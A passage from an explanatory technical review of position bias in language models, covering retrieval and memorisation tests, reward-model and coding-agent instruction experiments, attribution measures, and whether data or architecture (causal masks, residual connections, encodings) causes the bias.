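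Li and colleagues also gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at position 0, 4, 9, 14 or 19. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the answer document was in the middle. In the tests by Li and colleagues, most models still did best when it was first or last, but the gaps were much smaller. The gap averaged 4.1 points over all models and four languages, and the largest was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. The tests outside English used randomly chosen distractor documents, which are probably easier to dismiss than documents on the same subject.

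On the 500 English questions, every model except the smallest had a gap between 2.1 and 3.5 points. If moving the document changed whether an answer was correct on 10% of questions, in random directions, the expected gap across five positions would be about 2.3 points even if the model had no real preference for any position. The English results therefore give little evidence of position bias in the larger models, and their order in that column means very little.

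Extended reasoning came closest to removing the effect of position. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, had nearly uniform accuracy across positions in both tasks. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was already close to uniform without thinking mode, so thinking mode could do little to even it out, and it lowered the model's accuracy on those questions.

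Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than the ordinary one. They attributed the improvement to better handling of conflicting documents on 25 questions and better recognition of the relevant document on 18, and could not explain it on the other 22. They conclude that thinking models are almost immune to position bias, but the evidence comes from two models by the same company. Long reasoning also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

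#### An instruction in a configuration file

Unlike a document that contains the answer to a question, an instruction has no question pointing to it, and the model has to apply it throughout the task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether an instruction's position matters in a file that the coding agent Claude Code reads when it starts. The instruction told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the instruction, none of 524 functions had the comment, so its presence is a reliable sign of compliance.

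McMillan put the instruction at one of five positions in a 250-line file and ran 50 sessions with Sonnet 4.6 for each position.

| Line of the instruction | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that complied | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The largest gap is 5.9 points and the PSI is 0.09. Differences of this size often arise by chance (p = 0.83 for the overall test), and there is no sign of a dip in the middle.

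The result does not establish that position has no effect. McMillan reports Bayes-factor support for the absence of an effect for file size and conflicting instructions, but not for position. The observed difference was 5.9 points, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 12. The paper states that the data rule out effects above about 6 points, but that figure is the half-width of the interval, not its upper limit. In a simulation, the design had a 99% chance of detecting a shift of 10 points, so a much larger effect is unlikely in a file of this length. The effect could differ in a file of several thousand lines.

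Compliance depended more on position in the reply than on position in the file. On average, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session, which is a drop of about 1.3 percentage points from a starting rate of 65%. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis. The decline was uneven, and one of the three tasks with many functions showed no overall downward trend.

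The kind of code the agent writes also changes during a session, which could produce a false trend. In two tasks, however, compliance still declined when only one kind of file was counted. When the agent built an analytics page, compliance in component files was 98% for the first three functions of the session, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that.

#### Options in front of a reward model

A reward model is a network that scores candidate answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If it gives higher scores to answers from a certain place in a list, training may pass that preference on. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the correct answer appeared under each letter from A to D, and they calculated the standard deviation of the four accuracies. In the free-form test, the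 question listed the options in a sentence, and they compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. The results for school mathematics (GSM8K) and MMLU, in percentage points, were:

| Reward model | Multiple choice, mathematics | Multiple choice, MMLU | Free-form, mathematics | Free-form, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
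| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

The multiple-choice columns report standard deviations, so they are not directly comparable with the gaps in the other tables. A standard deviation of 27.7 over four positions means that the best and worst positions differ by at least 48 points. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, was strongly biased toward the last option, while the other four were biased toward the first option over the last.

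The ranking of the five reward models depends on the test format. Skywork-Llama-8B had the lowest figure in both multiple-choice columns but the second-highest free-form gap in mathematics, so a single test is a poor guide to a reward model's position bias. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether chatbots acquire these preferences from the reward models used to train them.

### Starting later in a memorised text

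If a model can recite a text, a tester can prompt it with a passage from the text and check whether the continuation matches. The offset is the number of tokens that the tester skips before the prompt begins. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues found that recall depends heavily on the offset (*Positional Fragility in LLMs*, 2025).

They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the tokens came from out-of-copyright books, which stood in for copyrighted text, and the rest came from educational web pages. Each book excerpt had 8,192 tokens, began with a start token and exactly filled one context window, so its tokens had the same position indices each time it appeared in training. Different groups of 500 excerpts appeared different numbers of times, from 1 to 128. Repeating text at the same positions also produced position dependence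 in Izzo's experiment.

Xu and colleagues had each model continue a prompt by choosing the most probable token at every step. They scored the output with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the true continuation appears in it in the right order. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. The middle columns of the next table show the results for prompts of 500 tokens from the start of the excerpt. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, described below, in which the memorised text began 4,000 tokens into the window.

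| Times seen in training | 1B, from window start | 8B, from window start | 1B, text 4,000 tokens in | 8B, text 4,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0.178 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

Given only the first 50 tokens of a window, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts that it had seen 128 times. Recall fell sharply in all three models when the prompt started at an offset of 64 or 128 tokens. Longer prompts improved recall at these offsets, but never to the level at offset 0. Increasing model size did not solve the problem either, since the 3B model did slightly better than the 8B model at both offsets. In one example from the 1B model, a prompt from the start of the window produced a nearly perfect continuation, a prompt from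 offset 128 produced only the first few tokens correctly, and a prompt from offset 2,048 produced repetitive text with scattered fragments of the original.

Such repetitive output could lower the score. But a 1B model trained only on 10,000 book excerpts, each seen 80 times, also lost verbatim recall at larger offsets while still writing coherent text. Repetitive output therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

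#### What an offset changes

Changing the offset does much more than move a passage. Take a prompt of 500 tokens at offset 128:

| | Offset 0 | Offset 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 0–499 of the excerpt | 128–627 |
| First token to recall | 500 | 628 |
| Text before the prompt in training | None | 128 tokens |
| Text before the prompt in the test | None | None |

At offset 0 the model receives the same input as in training, so its internal vectors are the same as they would be for that text in a training window. At offset 128 the tokens that preceded the prompt in training are missing. Every vector that depended on them changes, and a different token is now first, where an attention sink tends to form. The models used rotary encoding, so the distances between the remaining tokens still have the same direct effect on attention. The changed indices alone therefore cannot explain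 the fall in recall.

Changing the offset also changes the passage the model must recall, and the new passage might be harder. To avoid this problem, a test can compare a 628-token prompt from offset 0 with a 500-token prompt from offset 128. Both require the model to continue at token 628, and they differ only in whether they include the 128 opening tokens. Xu and colleagues' results come close to this comparison for the 8B model. With long prompts, its recall stayed high at offset 0 but was lower at offset 128, so the missing opening must affect recall.

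A similar confound affects the finding that short prompts work best at offset 0 in the 1B and 3B models. A 50-token prompt tests recall of the text from token 50 onwards, while a 3,000-token prompt tests recall from token 3,000 onwards. The smaller models may have memorised the later text less well. A cleaner test would keep the target passage fixed and change only how much of the preceding text the prompt includes.

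The opening might matter because of its content or its position. A tester could distinguish the two by replacing the missing 128 tokens with unrelated ones. If recall returned, the model would need only the right number of tokens before the passage; otherwise, it would need the words themselves. Xu and colleagues do not report this control, but two other studies provide evidence that the words matter. In the experiments in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, text placed before a long quoted prompt had little effect on which passages counted as memorised, although it moved the prompt deeper into the window.

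*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) covers models that learn to fill a gap using the text on both sides. Replacing the text before the gap with a distractor harmed recall more than replacing the text after it, and replacing both made recall collapse. The length and layout of the prompt did not explain the collapse. Neither study repeats Xu and colleagues' experiment, so the models in both studies may still have tied some of their recall to the start of the window.

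#### Removing the start token

Every excerpt began with the same special start token, so that token, rather than the opening words, might have triggered recall. Xu and colleagues retrained the 1B model with attention to the start token blocked. At offset 0, recall hardly changed, so the opening words are enough to trigger it. At offset 50, with prompts of 750 to 1,500 tokens, the retrained model recalled up to about 40 more tokens out of 500 (8%). Xu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on nearby text without the start token. Recall still fell as the offset grew, so the start token is not the main cause of the decline.

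#### Placing the text deeper in the window

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with text from randomly chosen books. The rest of the excerpt still appeared up to 256 times, but after an opening that varied. Models trained this way did not reproduce the repeated text. After 128 exposures, the 8B model scored 0.181, the level for unrelated texts, compared with 0.965 for text at the start of the window. The score was flat across offsets of up to 2,048 tokens within the retained text.

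The model had nevertheless learned a good deal about these passages that a test based only on recitation would miss. Its perplexity on the true continuation was 82.2 for passages it had seen once and 3.6 for those it had seen 128 times. Perplexity is measured with the correct earlier tokens in place, whereas in free continuation one wrong token can lead the model away from the text. At a perplexity of 3.6, the model typically gives each correct token a probability of 0.28, which is far too low to produce 500 correct tokens in a row.

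The prompts also gave the model less context than it had in training, because they came only from the retained text, which had always followed 4,000 other tokens. Putting 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt would test whether the model can recite the passage under conditions closer to training. The experiment also always chose the most probable token, and other ways of generating text might extract more.

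A developer who wants to know whether a model has memorised a text should therefore take prompts from several points in it, test each one with and without other text before it, and record the probability of the true continuation as well as exact matches. Testing only document openings can overstate how easily users would trigger recitation from the middle of a text, and can miss memorised text that never appeared at the start of a training window.

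### Comparing contributions inside the network

A model may depend on position in ways that don't show up in its task score. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributes to predicting the next word in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The first two use absolute position vectors and the other two use rotary encoding.

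Their measure, layer conductance, begins with a blank input whose embeddings are all zero and gradually turns it into the real input. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 (blank) to 1 (real), let $h_{\ell,s,d}$ be component $d$ of the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and let $f$ be the logit of the next token. The contribution of position $s$ is

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

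The first factor is how sensitive the logit is to that component, and the second is how fast the component changes as the input fades in. By the chain rule, the contributions of all positions in a layer add up to the total change in the logit. Rahimi and colleagues divide each position's contribution by that total to get its share.

Certain words tend to occur in certain places, which would distort a simple average by position. The test avoided this by sliding a 10-word window along each text one word at a time. A word enters at position 10, moves to position 9 in the next window and eventually reaches position 1. Removing the words near the ends of the text that did not pass through all 10 positions left every position with exactly the same set of words.

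The test used eight texts, including transcribed stories, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts, as well as a version of one story with its words in random order. Within each layer, contributions varied with position in almost the same way for every text, with correlations above 0.99. The general pattern therefore does not depend on grammar or meaning. However, every curve has one tall peak at the end, which makes high correlations easier to reach, so smaller differences between texts could still exist.

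The last two of the ten positions made about 30 to 40% of the total contribution in early layers, compared with 20% for an even split. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer nearly all of the contribution came from the last word. The first two positions contributed more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and less in deeper layers. Windows of 50 words gave similar results in the three models reported at that length.

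Part of the growing preference for recent words follows from how the network produces its output. A decoder computes the next token's logits only from the final vector at the last position, so earlier words influence the prediction through information that attention has already copied into that vector. Conductance in a deep layer therefore measures where the information is stored, not which word it came from. The profiles from early layers are better evidence of which words the model relies on.

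In a window of ten words, the first word is also always nine places from the last word. Its extra contribution could come from being at the start of the input or from its distance to the last word. Comparing windows of several lengths would help to separate these two effects.

The effect of position also depended on the type of word. Function words, such as "the" and "of", gained more influence near the end of the window, while nouns, verbs and other content words kept more influence near the start. All four models showed both differences in most of their layers. A position profile averaged over all words can therefore hide a difference that matters for a particular dataset, such as one made up mostly of names and numbers.

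## Deciding whether data or architecture caused the pattern

A test can show that a model depends on position without showing why. If a search model misses evidence at the end of documents, the cause may be training examples that had the evidence near the start. The model's attention mask or positional encoding could also favour early tokens regardless of the training data. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in where the relevant text appears, then keep the data fixed and change one part of the architecture.

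The results of the data experiment can be split into two parts. Let $G$ be a model's score on early evidence minus its score on late evidence. One copy, trained on early evidence, has the gap $G_{\text{early}}$, and another, trained on late evidence, has the gap $G_{\text{late}}$. Then

$$\text{part that follows the data} = \frac{G_{\text{early}} - G_{\text{late}}}{2}, \qquad \text{part that stays} = \frac{G_{\text{early}} + G_{\text{late}}}{2}.$$

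If the gaps are 0.30 and −0.20, for example, a part of size 0.25 changes sign with the data and a part of 0.05 stays the same. This split is valid only if the two datasets are equally skewed in opposite directions. The part that stays the same could come from the architecture, from earlier training, or from test questions that are easier at one end.

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. Published models with different encodings usually also differ in size and training text, so comparing them proves little. Better tests are to change one component and retrain, or to examine a network with random weights, which no data has influenced.

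### Questions answered only in the first sentence

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports an early version of the data experiment. It uses SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, which models answer by marking the start and end of a span in the passage. Of the 87,599 training questions, 28,263 have their answer in the first sentence. Ko and colleagues trained BERT, XLNet (a transformer with relative encodings) and BiDAF (an older recurrent network) on only those questions, and compared them with versions trained on an equally large random sample. The table gives their F1 scores on the ordinary test questions.

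| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answer in first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Same questions, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

The BERT model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.81 when the test answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else.

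Shuffling the sentences of each training passage kept the same questions and answers but spread the answers over the passage, and it restored most of the lost performance (last row of the table). This makes it unlikely that the model failed on other questions because those answered in the first sentence were of a special kind, such as requests for definitions.

Training on answers from other sentences also caused a bias, though a weaker one. BERT scored 43.14 after training on second-sentence answers and 66.69 after training on answers from the fifth sentence or later, even though that set was smaller. Ko and colleagues point out that later sentences begin at more varied positions, so the answers in them are more spread out.

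All three architectures learned the bias, and XLNet's relative encodings only reduced it. But the experiment is an extreme case because every training answer came from the same sentence position. These models also output positions directly, so "point near the start" is an easy rule for them to learn.

### Search models trained on early, middle or late evidence

Yu and colleagues ran a larger version in 2026 with dense retrievers, search models that turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by similarity. A dense retriever doesn't output a position, so it can't acquire a bias in the same direct way.

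Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into three equal segments and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one segment could answer. Three ranking models then scored every segment against the query. The researchers kept a query only if all three models scored the intended segment higher than the others by a set margin, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million candidates. Another language model checked the kept queries and judged that 90.4% had their answer only in the intended segment.

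From this pool they built four training sets of about 41,000 examples with the same mix of document lengths. The evidence was always early in the first set, always in the middle in the second, always late in the third, and evenly divided among the three positions in the fourth. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, four encoders and four decoders, on each set, for a total of 32 runs.

The next table gives each model's PSI (0 means no sensitivity to position) on SQuAD-PosQ, a version of SQuAD that groups questions by the position of the answer.

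| Model | Type, encoding | Early | Middle | Late | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder, learned | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | Encoder, learned | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder, rotary | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder, rotary | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | Decoder, learned | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
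| BLOOM-560M | Decoder, ALiBi | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | Decoder, none | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Decoder, rotary | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

All eight models performed best when the evidence was near the position it had held in training. The reversal is clear in ModernBERT-large's nDCG@10 scores on FineWeb-PosQ, a benchmark with longer passages. This score is 1 when the right document ranks first and 0 when it is outside the top ten.

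| Training evidence | Test evidence early | Test evidence late |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| Late | 0.475 | 0.743 |

The gaps are 0.331 and −0.268, so 0.30 follows the data and only 0.03 stays.

Balanced data gave every model its lowest PSI, reducing GPT-2-medium's from 0.592 to 0.080. It also gave five of the eight models their best average score on SQuAD-PosQ, and the other three scored within 0.007 of their best.

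The architecture still seems to affect how strongly a model reacts to skewed data. After training on early evidence, three of the four decoders had a PSI above 0.53, while no encoder exceeded 0.433. But the models also differ in size, pretraining text and how they form the document vector, so this comparison doesn't isolate the causal mask. Yu and colleagues tested one of these differences by training ModernBERT-base with four ways of forming the document vector. The direction of the bias followed the training data each time.

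Some earlier tendencies remained in the models' vectors after skewed training. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues moved the relevant passage through ten places in a document and measured the similarity between the query and document vectors. In five of the eight models, similarity peaked clearly at the training position. GPT-2-medium's similarity peaked at the last place after all three kinds of skewed training, even though its search results followed the training data.

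A model also needs position information from its architecture to learn a position bias from data. Yu and colleagues set BERT's position vectors to zero, kept them there, and repeated the fine-tuning. They measured the direction of the bias as the slope of the score across six groups of answer positions. Removing the position vectors changed the slope from −0.0297 to 0.0010 after training on early answers, and from 0.0476 to −0.0001 after training on late answers. The model could still search, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.47, but it could no longer learn a preference for either end. TinyLlama-NoPE, which still gets position information from its causal mask, did learn the bias.

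#### Position or content

The opening of an article differs in content from its ending, so a model trained on examples where the evidence appears early might have learned to prefer introductory material. Two checks test for this possibility.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues cut each test document into five segments and reversed their order. For ModernBERT-base trained on early evidence, moving evidence from the front of documents to the back lowered the score from 0.435 to 0.187. After training on late evidence, the same move raised the score from 0.238 to 0.458. The model's preference therefore depended on the evidence's new position. Reversal evidently changes something else too, because Qwen3-0.6B with balanced training improved by about 0.15 or more whether the evidence moved forwards or backwards.

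In the other check, Yu and colleagues moved a single evidence segment to the beginning, middle or end of its document and kept the other two segments the same. They then calculated how much of the variation in average scores came from the segment's new position and how much from its original role in the article. Position accounted for 83–92% of the variation in ModernBERT-base and 67–98% in Qwen3-0.6B after skewed training, but at most 2.1% after balanced training. When they repeated the check on FineWeb-PosQ with the other segments in natural order, position's share fell as low as 22% for one Qwen model trained on skewed data. Physical position is the main factor in most of these tests, but content also contributes.

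#### Benchmarks that reward an early bias

Standard search benchmarks do not control where the evidence appears in a document. Yu and colleagues examined three and found that most of the evidence in HotpotQA and FEVER is near the start of documents, while in SciFact it is more spread out. The table gives the average score over the eight models.

| Training evidence | SciFact | HotpotQA | FEVER | Average |
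|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.491 | 0.393 |
| Middle | 0.368 | 0.192 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Late | 0.340 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.220 |
| Balanced | 0.393 | 0.284 | 0.357 | 0.345 |

A developer who chose by average score would pick the model trained on early evidence, although it does much worse when the evidence comes later. An early bias is useful if real documents resemble FEVER, but the developer cannot tell from the average alone whether a model finds relevant text or mostly relies on the openings of documents. Reporting a separate score for each evidence position makes it possible to tell.

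#### How far the result extends

A language model wrote all the training queries, and their style could vary with the position of the evidence. But the bias also appeared when Yu and colleagues tested the Qwen models, fine-tuned only on English, on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. Training on early evidence gave a score of 0.639 when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 0.300 when it came after the first 500. Training on late evidence gave 0.351 and 0.604, respectively. A quirk of the English queries is therefore unlikely to explain the bias.

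Because the experiment covers only fine-tuning, it shows that a modest amount of new data can redirect a pretrained model's bias, but not how much of the original bias came from the pretraining data. The skewed sets put all their evidence in one third of the document, a more extreme skew than in most natural datasets. The main runs used one random seed, although three repetitions with newly drawn data gave the same pattern for ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B.

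### How a causal mask favours the first token

Architectural explanations have mostly focused on the "lost in the middle" effect. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, dipping when the answer was in the middle of a long prompt. As the previous section showed, the effect is much weaker in most recent models.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in networks made only of attention layers, a causal mask favours early tokens more strongly as the network gets deeper. In the first layer, each token averages the inputs it can see. In the second, it averages vectors that already contain earlier tokens, so an early token contributes both directly and through every token after it. Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers gives the total share of each input token in each output.

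The middle columns of the next table show the shares for the last of three tokens when attention is spread evenly over visible tokens.

| Layers | First | Middle | Last | First, with residual | Middle, with residual | Last, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
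| 4 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Without the residual connections explained below, the first token's share approaches 1. Wu and colleagues proved that this happens for learned attention too, as long as the weight matrices stay bounded. Softmax then gives every visible token at least some minimum weight $\varepsilon$, and after $t + 1$ layers the share of the token at position $j > 0$ is at most

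$$C(1 - j\varepsilon)^t,$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. The bound shrinks with depth, and faster for later positions. A sliding window slows the process but does not stop it.

An encoding that favours nearby tokens works against the mask. With an ALiBi slope of $m$, every route from one token to another $x$ places later has the same total penalty, because its steps add up to $x$. The weight of each route is roughly proportional to $e^{-mx}$. But the number of routes through $t + 1$ layers is $\binom{t+x}{x}$, which grows with distance. The total influence is therefore proportional, within constant factors, to

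$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

which peaks near $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. At a slope of 0.5, the peak is about 9 tokens back for $t = 6$ and 37 tokens back for $t = 24$. Each layer favours the nearest tokens, but a deep stack of such layers gives most influence to tokens further back. Wu and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for rotary encoding under the assumption that models rely on slow rotations.

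### Adding the residual connections

The theorem predicts that the first token will dominate, but in real models both ends do. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. The theorem leaves out the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the vector the layer received. This lets a token keep its own information without sharing it through attention.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include this step by replacing each layer's attention matrix $A$ with

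$$R = (1 - \lambda)I + \lambda A,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. The right-hand columns of the three-token table use $\lambda = 0.5$. With two or three layers, both ends have a larger share than the middle. With one layer or four, the U-shape is absent, so its appearance depends on the balance between depth and residual strength.

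Under an assumption about how attention shifts from one position to the next, Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that the causal mask moves influence towards early tokens as layers are added. Stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards recent ones. In the limit of infinite depth, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the values of $\lambda$ sum to infinity. A residual connection of constant strength therefore delays the collapse without preventing it.

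They tested the theory on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each position, they measured how strongly a small change in the input embedding affects the probability of the predicted next token. They then compared this profile of influence with three predicted profiles. For each comparison, they calculated the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with $\lambda$ measured separately in each layer.

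The predictions for the ALiBi models used only the mask, the ALiBi slopes, the number of layers and the measured values of $\lambda$. Without using the words, they still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured profiles. Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention output in six trained models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change at each end in all 24 comparisons. These results are good evidence that the architecture shapes influence in trained models.

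The argument doesn't fully separate architecture from data, because training determines the size of each layer's attention output, and therefore the value of $\lambda$. The predictions for the rotary models also used averages of the learned attention and value matrices. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) calls the argument partly circular for this reason.

### The U-shape before any training

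Chowdhury removed the influence of data by examining networks with random weights. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, he measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final vector. The curve of influence against token position was U-shaped and almost the same with and without rotary encoding (rank correlation 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 models, which use absolute position vectors, also had U-shaped curves.

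Rotary encoding makes no difference at this stage because random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating them leaves the distribution of their dot products unchanged, so average attention is still spread evenly over the visible tokens. The mask and residual connections then produce the U-shape, much as in the three-token example.

The pattern also persisted after pretraining. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one in the untrained model, and about 1,000 times the influence in the pretrained model. Pretraining added local peaks, such as those at the boundaries between unrelated documents, but influence stayed low in the middle positions.

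The paper overstates how weak the middle must be. It describes a "dead zone" where influence shrinks as $1/(H-1)!$ for $H$ layers, or by a factor of about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ for 24 layers. That factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With them, information can skip most layers, and the measured ratio is only about 100.

#### From influence to wrong answers

A token can have little influence on average and still determine the answer to a particular question. Chowdhury states that his measure does not directly measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) reaches a more cautious mathematical conclusion, in which the effect depends on further conditions besides masks and residual connections.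 For example, an advantage for recent tokens requires that the model's output step or the task itself favour the end of the input.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) provides some evidence connecting attention to errors. It tested models on finding the value that belongs to a key in a list of 50 pairs. The models' attention patterns closely matched their errors by position, and the paper traced these patterns partly to components of the internal vectors that rise or fall steadily along the text. Because the models were already trained, this identifies a mechanism but doesn't show whether the data or the architecture created it.

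### A U-shaped curve from two memory tasks

Training from scratch on artificial data can show which patterns of accuracy a given architecture learns. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight labeled items followed by a query. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query.

When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly, as the theorem predicts. A U-shape appeared only when the match was always either the first or the last item in training, and only in networks with sinusoidal or rotary encodings. A network with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favour the start but could not learn to favour the end. When the match was always in the middle during training, the networks with encodings learned to favour the middle.

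The networks in this experiment were tiny and the theoretical model has no residual connections, so the result may not carry over to a full transformer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained complete GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 architectures from random weights on two tasks from research on human memory. Each input was a list of 64 nouns.

In "free recall", the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In "running span", it had to repeat the last $n$ words, where $n$ was a random number from 1 to 7, so it had to repeat the last word every time but the seventh from the end only one time in seven.

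Models that Salvatore and colleagues trained on free recall were almost perfectly accurate at every list position, but tended to start from the beginning of the list. Models trained on running span recalled the last words better. When the two tasks were combined in training, the two GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama-3.2, with 1 billion parameters, still recalled almost everything, and the combined training mainly affected which word it recalled first, which came from either end of the list. A second set of tasks, in which the models filled in missing parts of a sequence, gave similar results, again with a much weaker U-shape in Llama.

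They also kept the free-recall data fixed and changed the architecture. A recurrent network, which reads in order, favoured the start of the list, as GPT-2 did. T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, began recall almost equally often at any word. The advantage for early words therefore seems to require both one-directional processing and a task that covers the whole list. But T5 and GPT-2 differ in more than their masks, so a GPT-2 model trained without the mask on its input list would be a cleaner comparison.

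Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted the attention layers that had strong attention sinks on the first token. This removed the U-shape from both GPT-2 models and lowered recall across the list, but barely affected running span, so the sinks support recall of the whole list. The intervention applied dropout to entire layers, so it may have damaged other functions too.

### Which claims conflict

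Chowdhury concludes that the lost-in-the-middle effect is a "structural inevitability" of deep decoders. If this is a claim about accuracy, the free-recall experiment contradicts it. GPT-2 has both a causal mask and residual connections, yet it recalled nearly the whole list after training on a task in which every position mattered equally. Elsewhere, Chowdhury makes the weaker claim that the architecture creates a starting bias that training can in principle overcome, and the other experiments are consistent with that.

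A causal mask can cause early bias in a decoder, but early bias can also occur without one. BERT and ModernBERT have no causal mask, yet both favoured early evidence after training on examples with early evidence. Earlier studies found the same bias in other encoder-based search models.

The statements about rotary encoding are compatible because one applies before training and the others after it. Chowdhury found that the encoding makes no difference in an untrained network. Wu and colleagues and Herasimchyk and colleagues describe trained networks, where queries and keys are no longer random and an encoding can direct attention to nearby tokens or help the model learn a preference for the end.

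Fine-tuning is a further stage, and Chowdhury left open whether training aimed at particular positions could overcome the starting bias. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this question by removing each third of a document in turn and measuring how much Qwen3-0.6B's document vector changed.

| Training | Beginning removed | Middle removed | End removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
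| Early evidence | 0.257 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Middle evidence | 0.135 | 0.191 | 0.109 |
| Late evidence | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.278 |
| Balanced | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

Before fine-tuning, the middle of a document had about a tenth as much effect as the end. Balanced training raised this to two thirds, and training on examples with evidence in the middle made the middle the most influential part. About 41,000 examples were therefore enough to change the starting bias, at least in a model of this size that produces document vectors. A chatbot that has to find a fact in a very long prompt might be harder to change.

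It is uncertain what caused the effect in the large chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested. Their architecture favored both ends of the input from the start, but training on ordinary text may also reward attention to openings and recent words, as the combined memory tasks did. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. A direct test would be to pretrain the same decoder on text collections that differ only in where the useful information appears, and to track each position's influence and the model's accuracy throughout training.

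For a developer with a biased model, the data experiment is easier to start with. All 32 fine-tuning runs by Yu and colleagues took about six hours on eight A100 graphics processors, not counting data preparation and testing. If the bias reverses with the data, the developer can correct it without changing the architecture. If much of the bias remains, the next step is to repeat the training with a different mask or encoding.

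## Changing what a model learns from position

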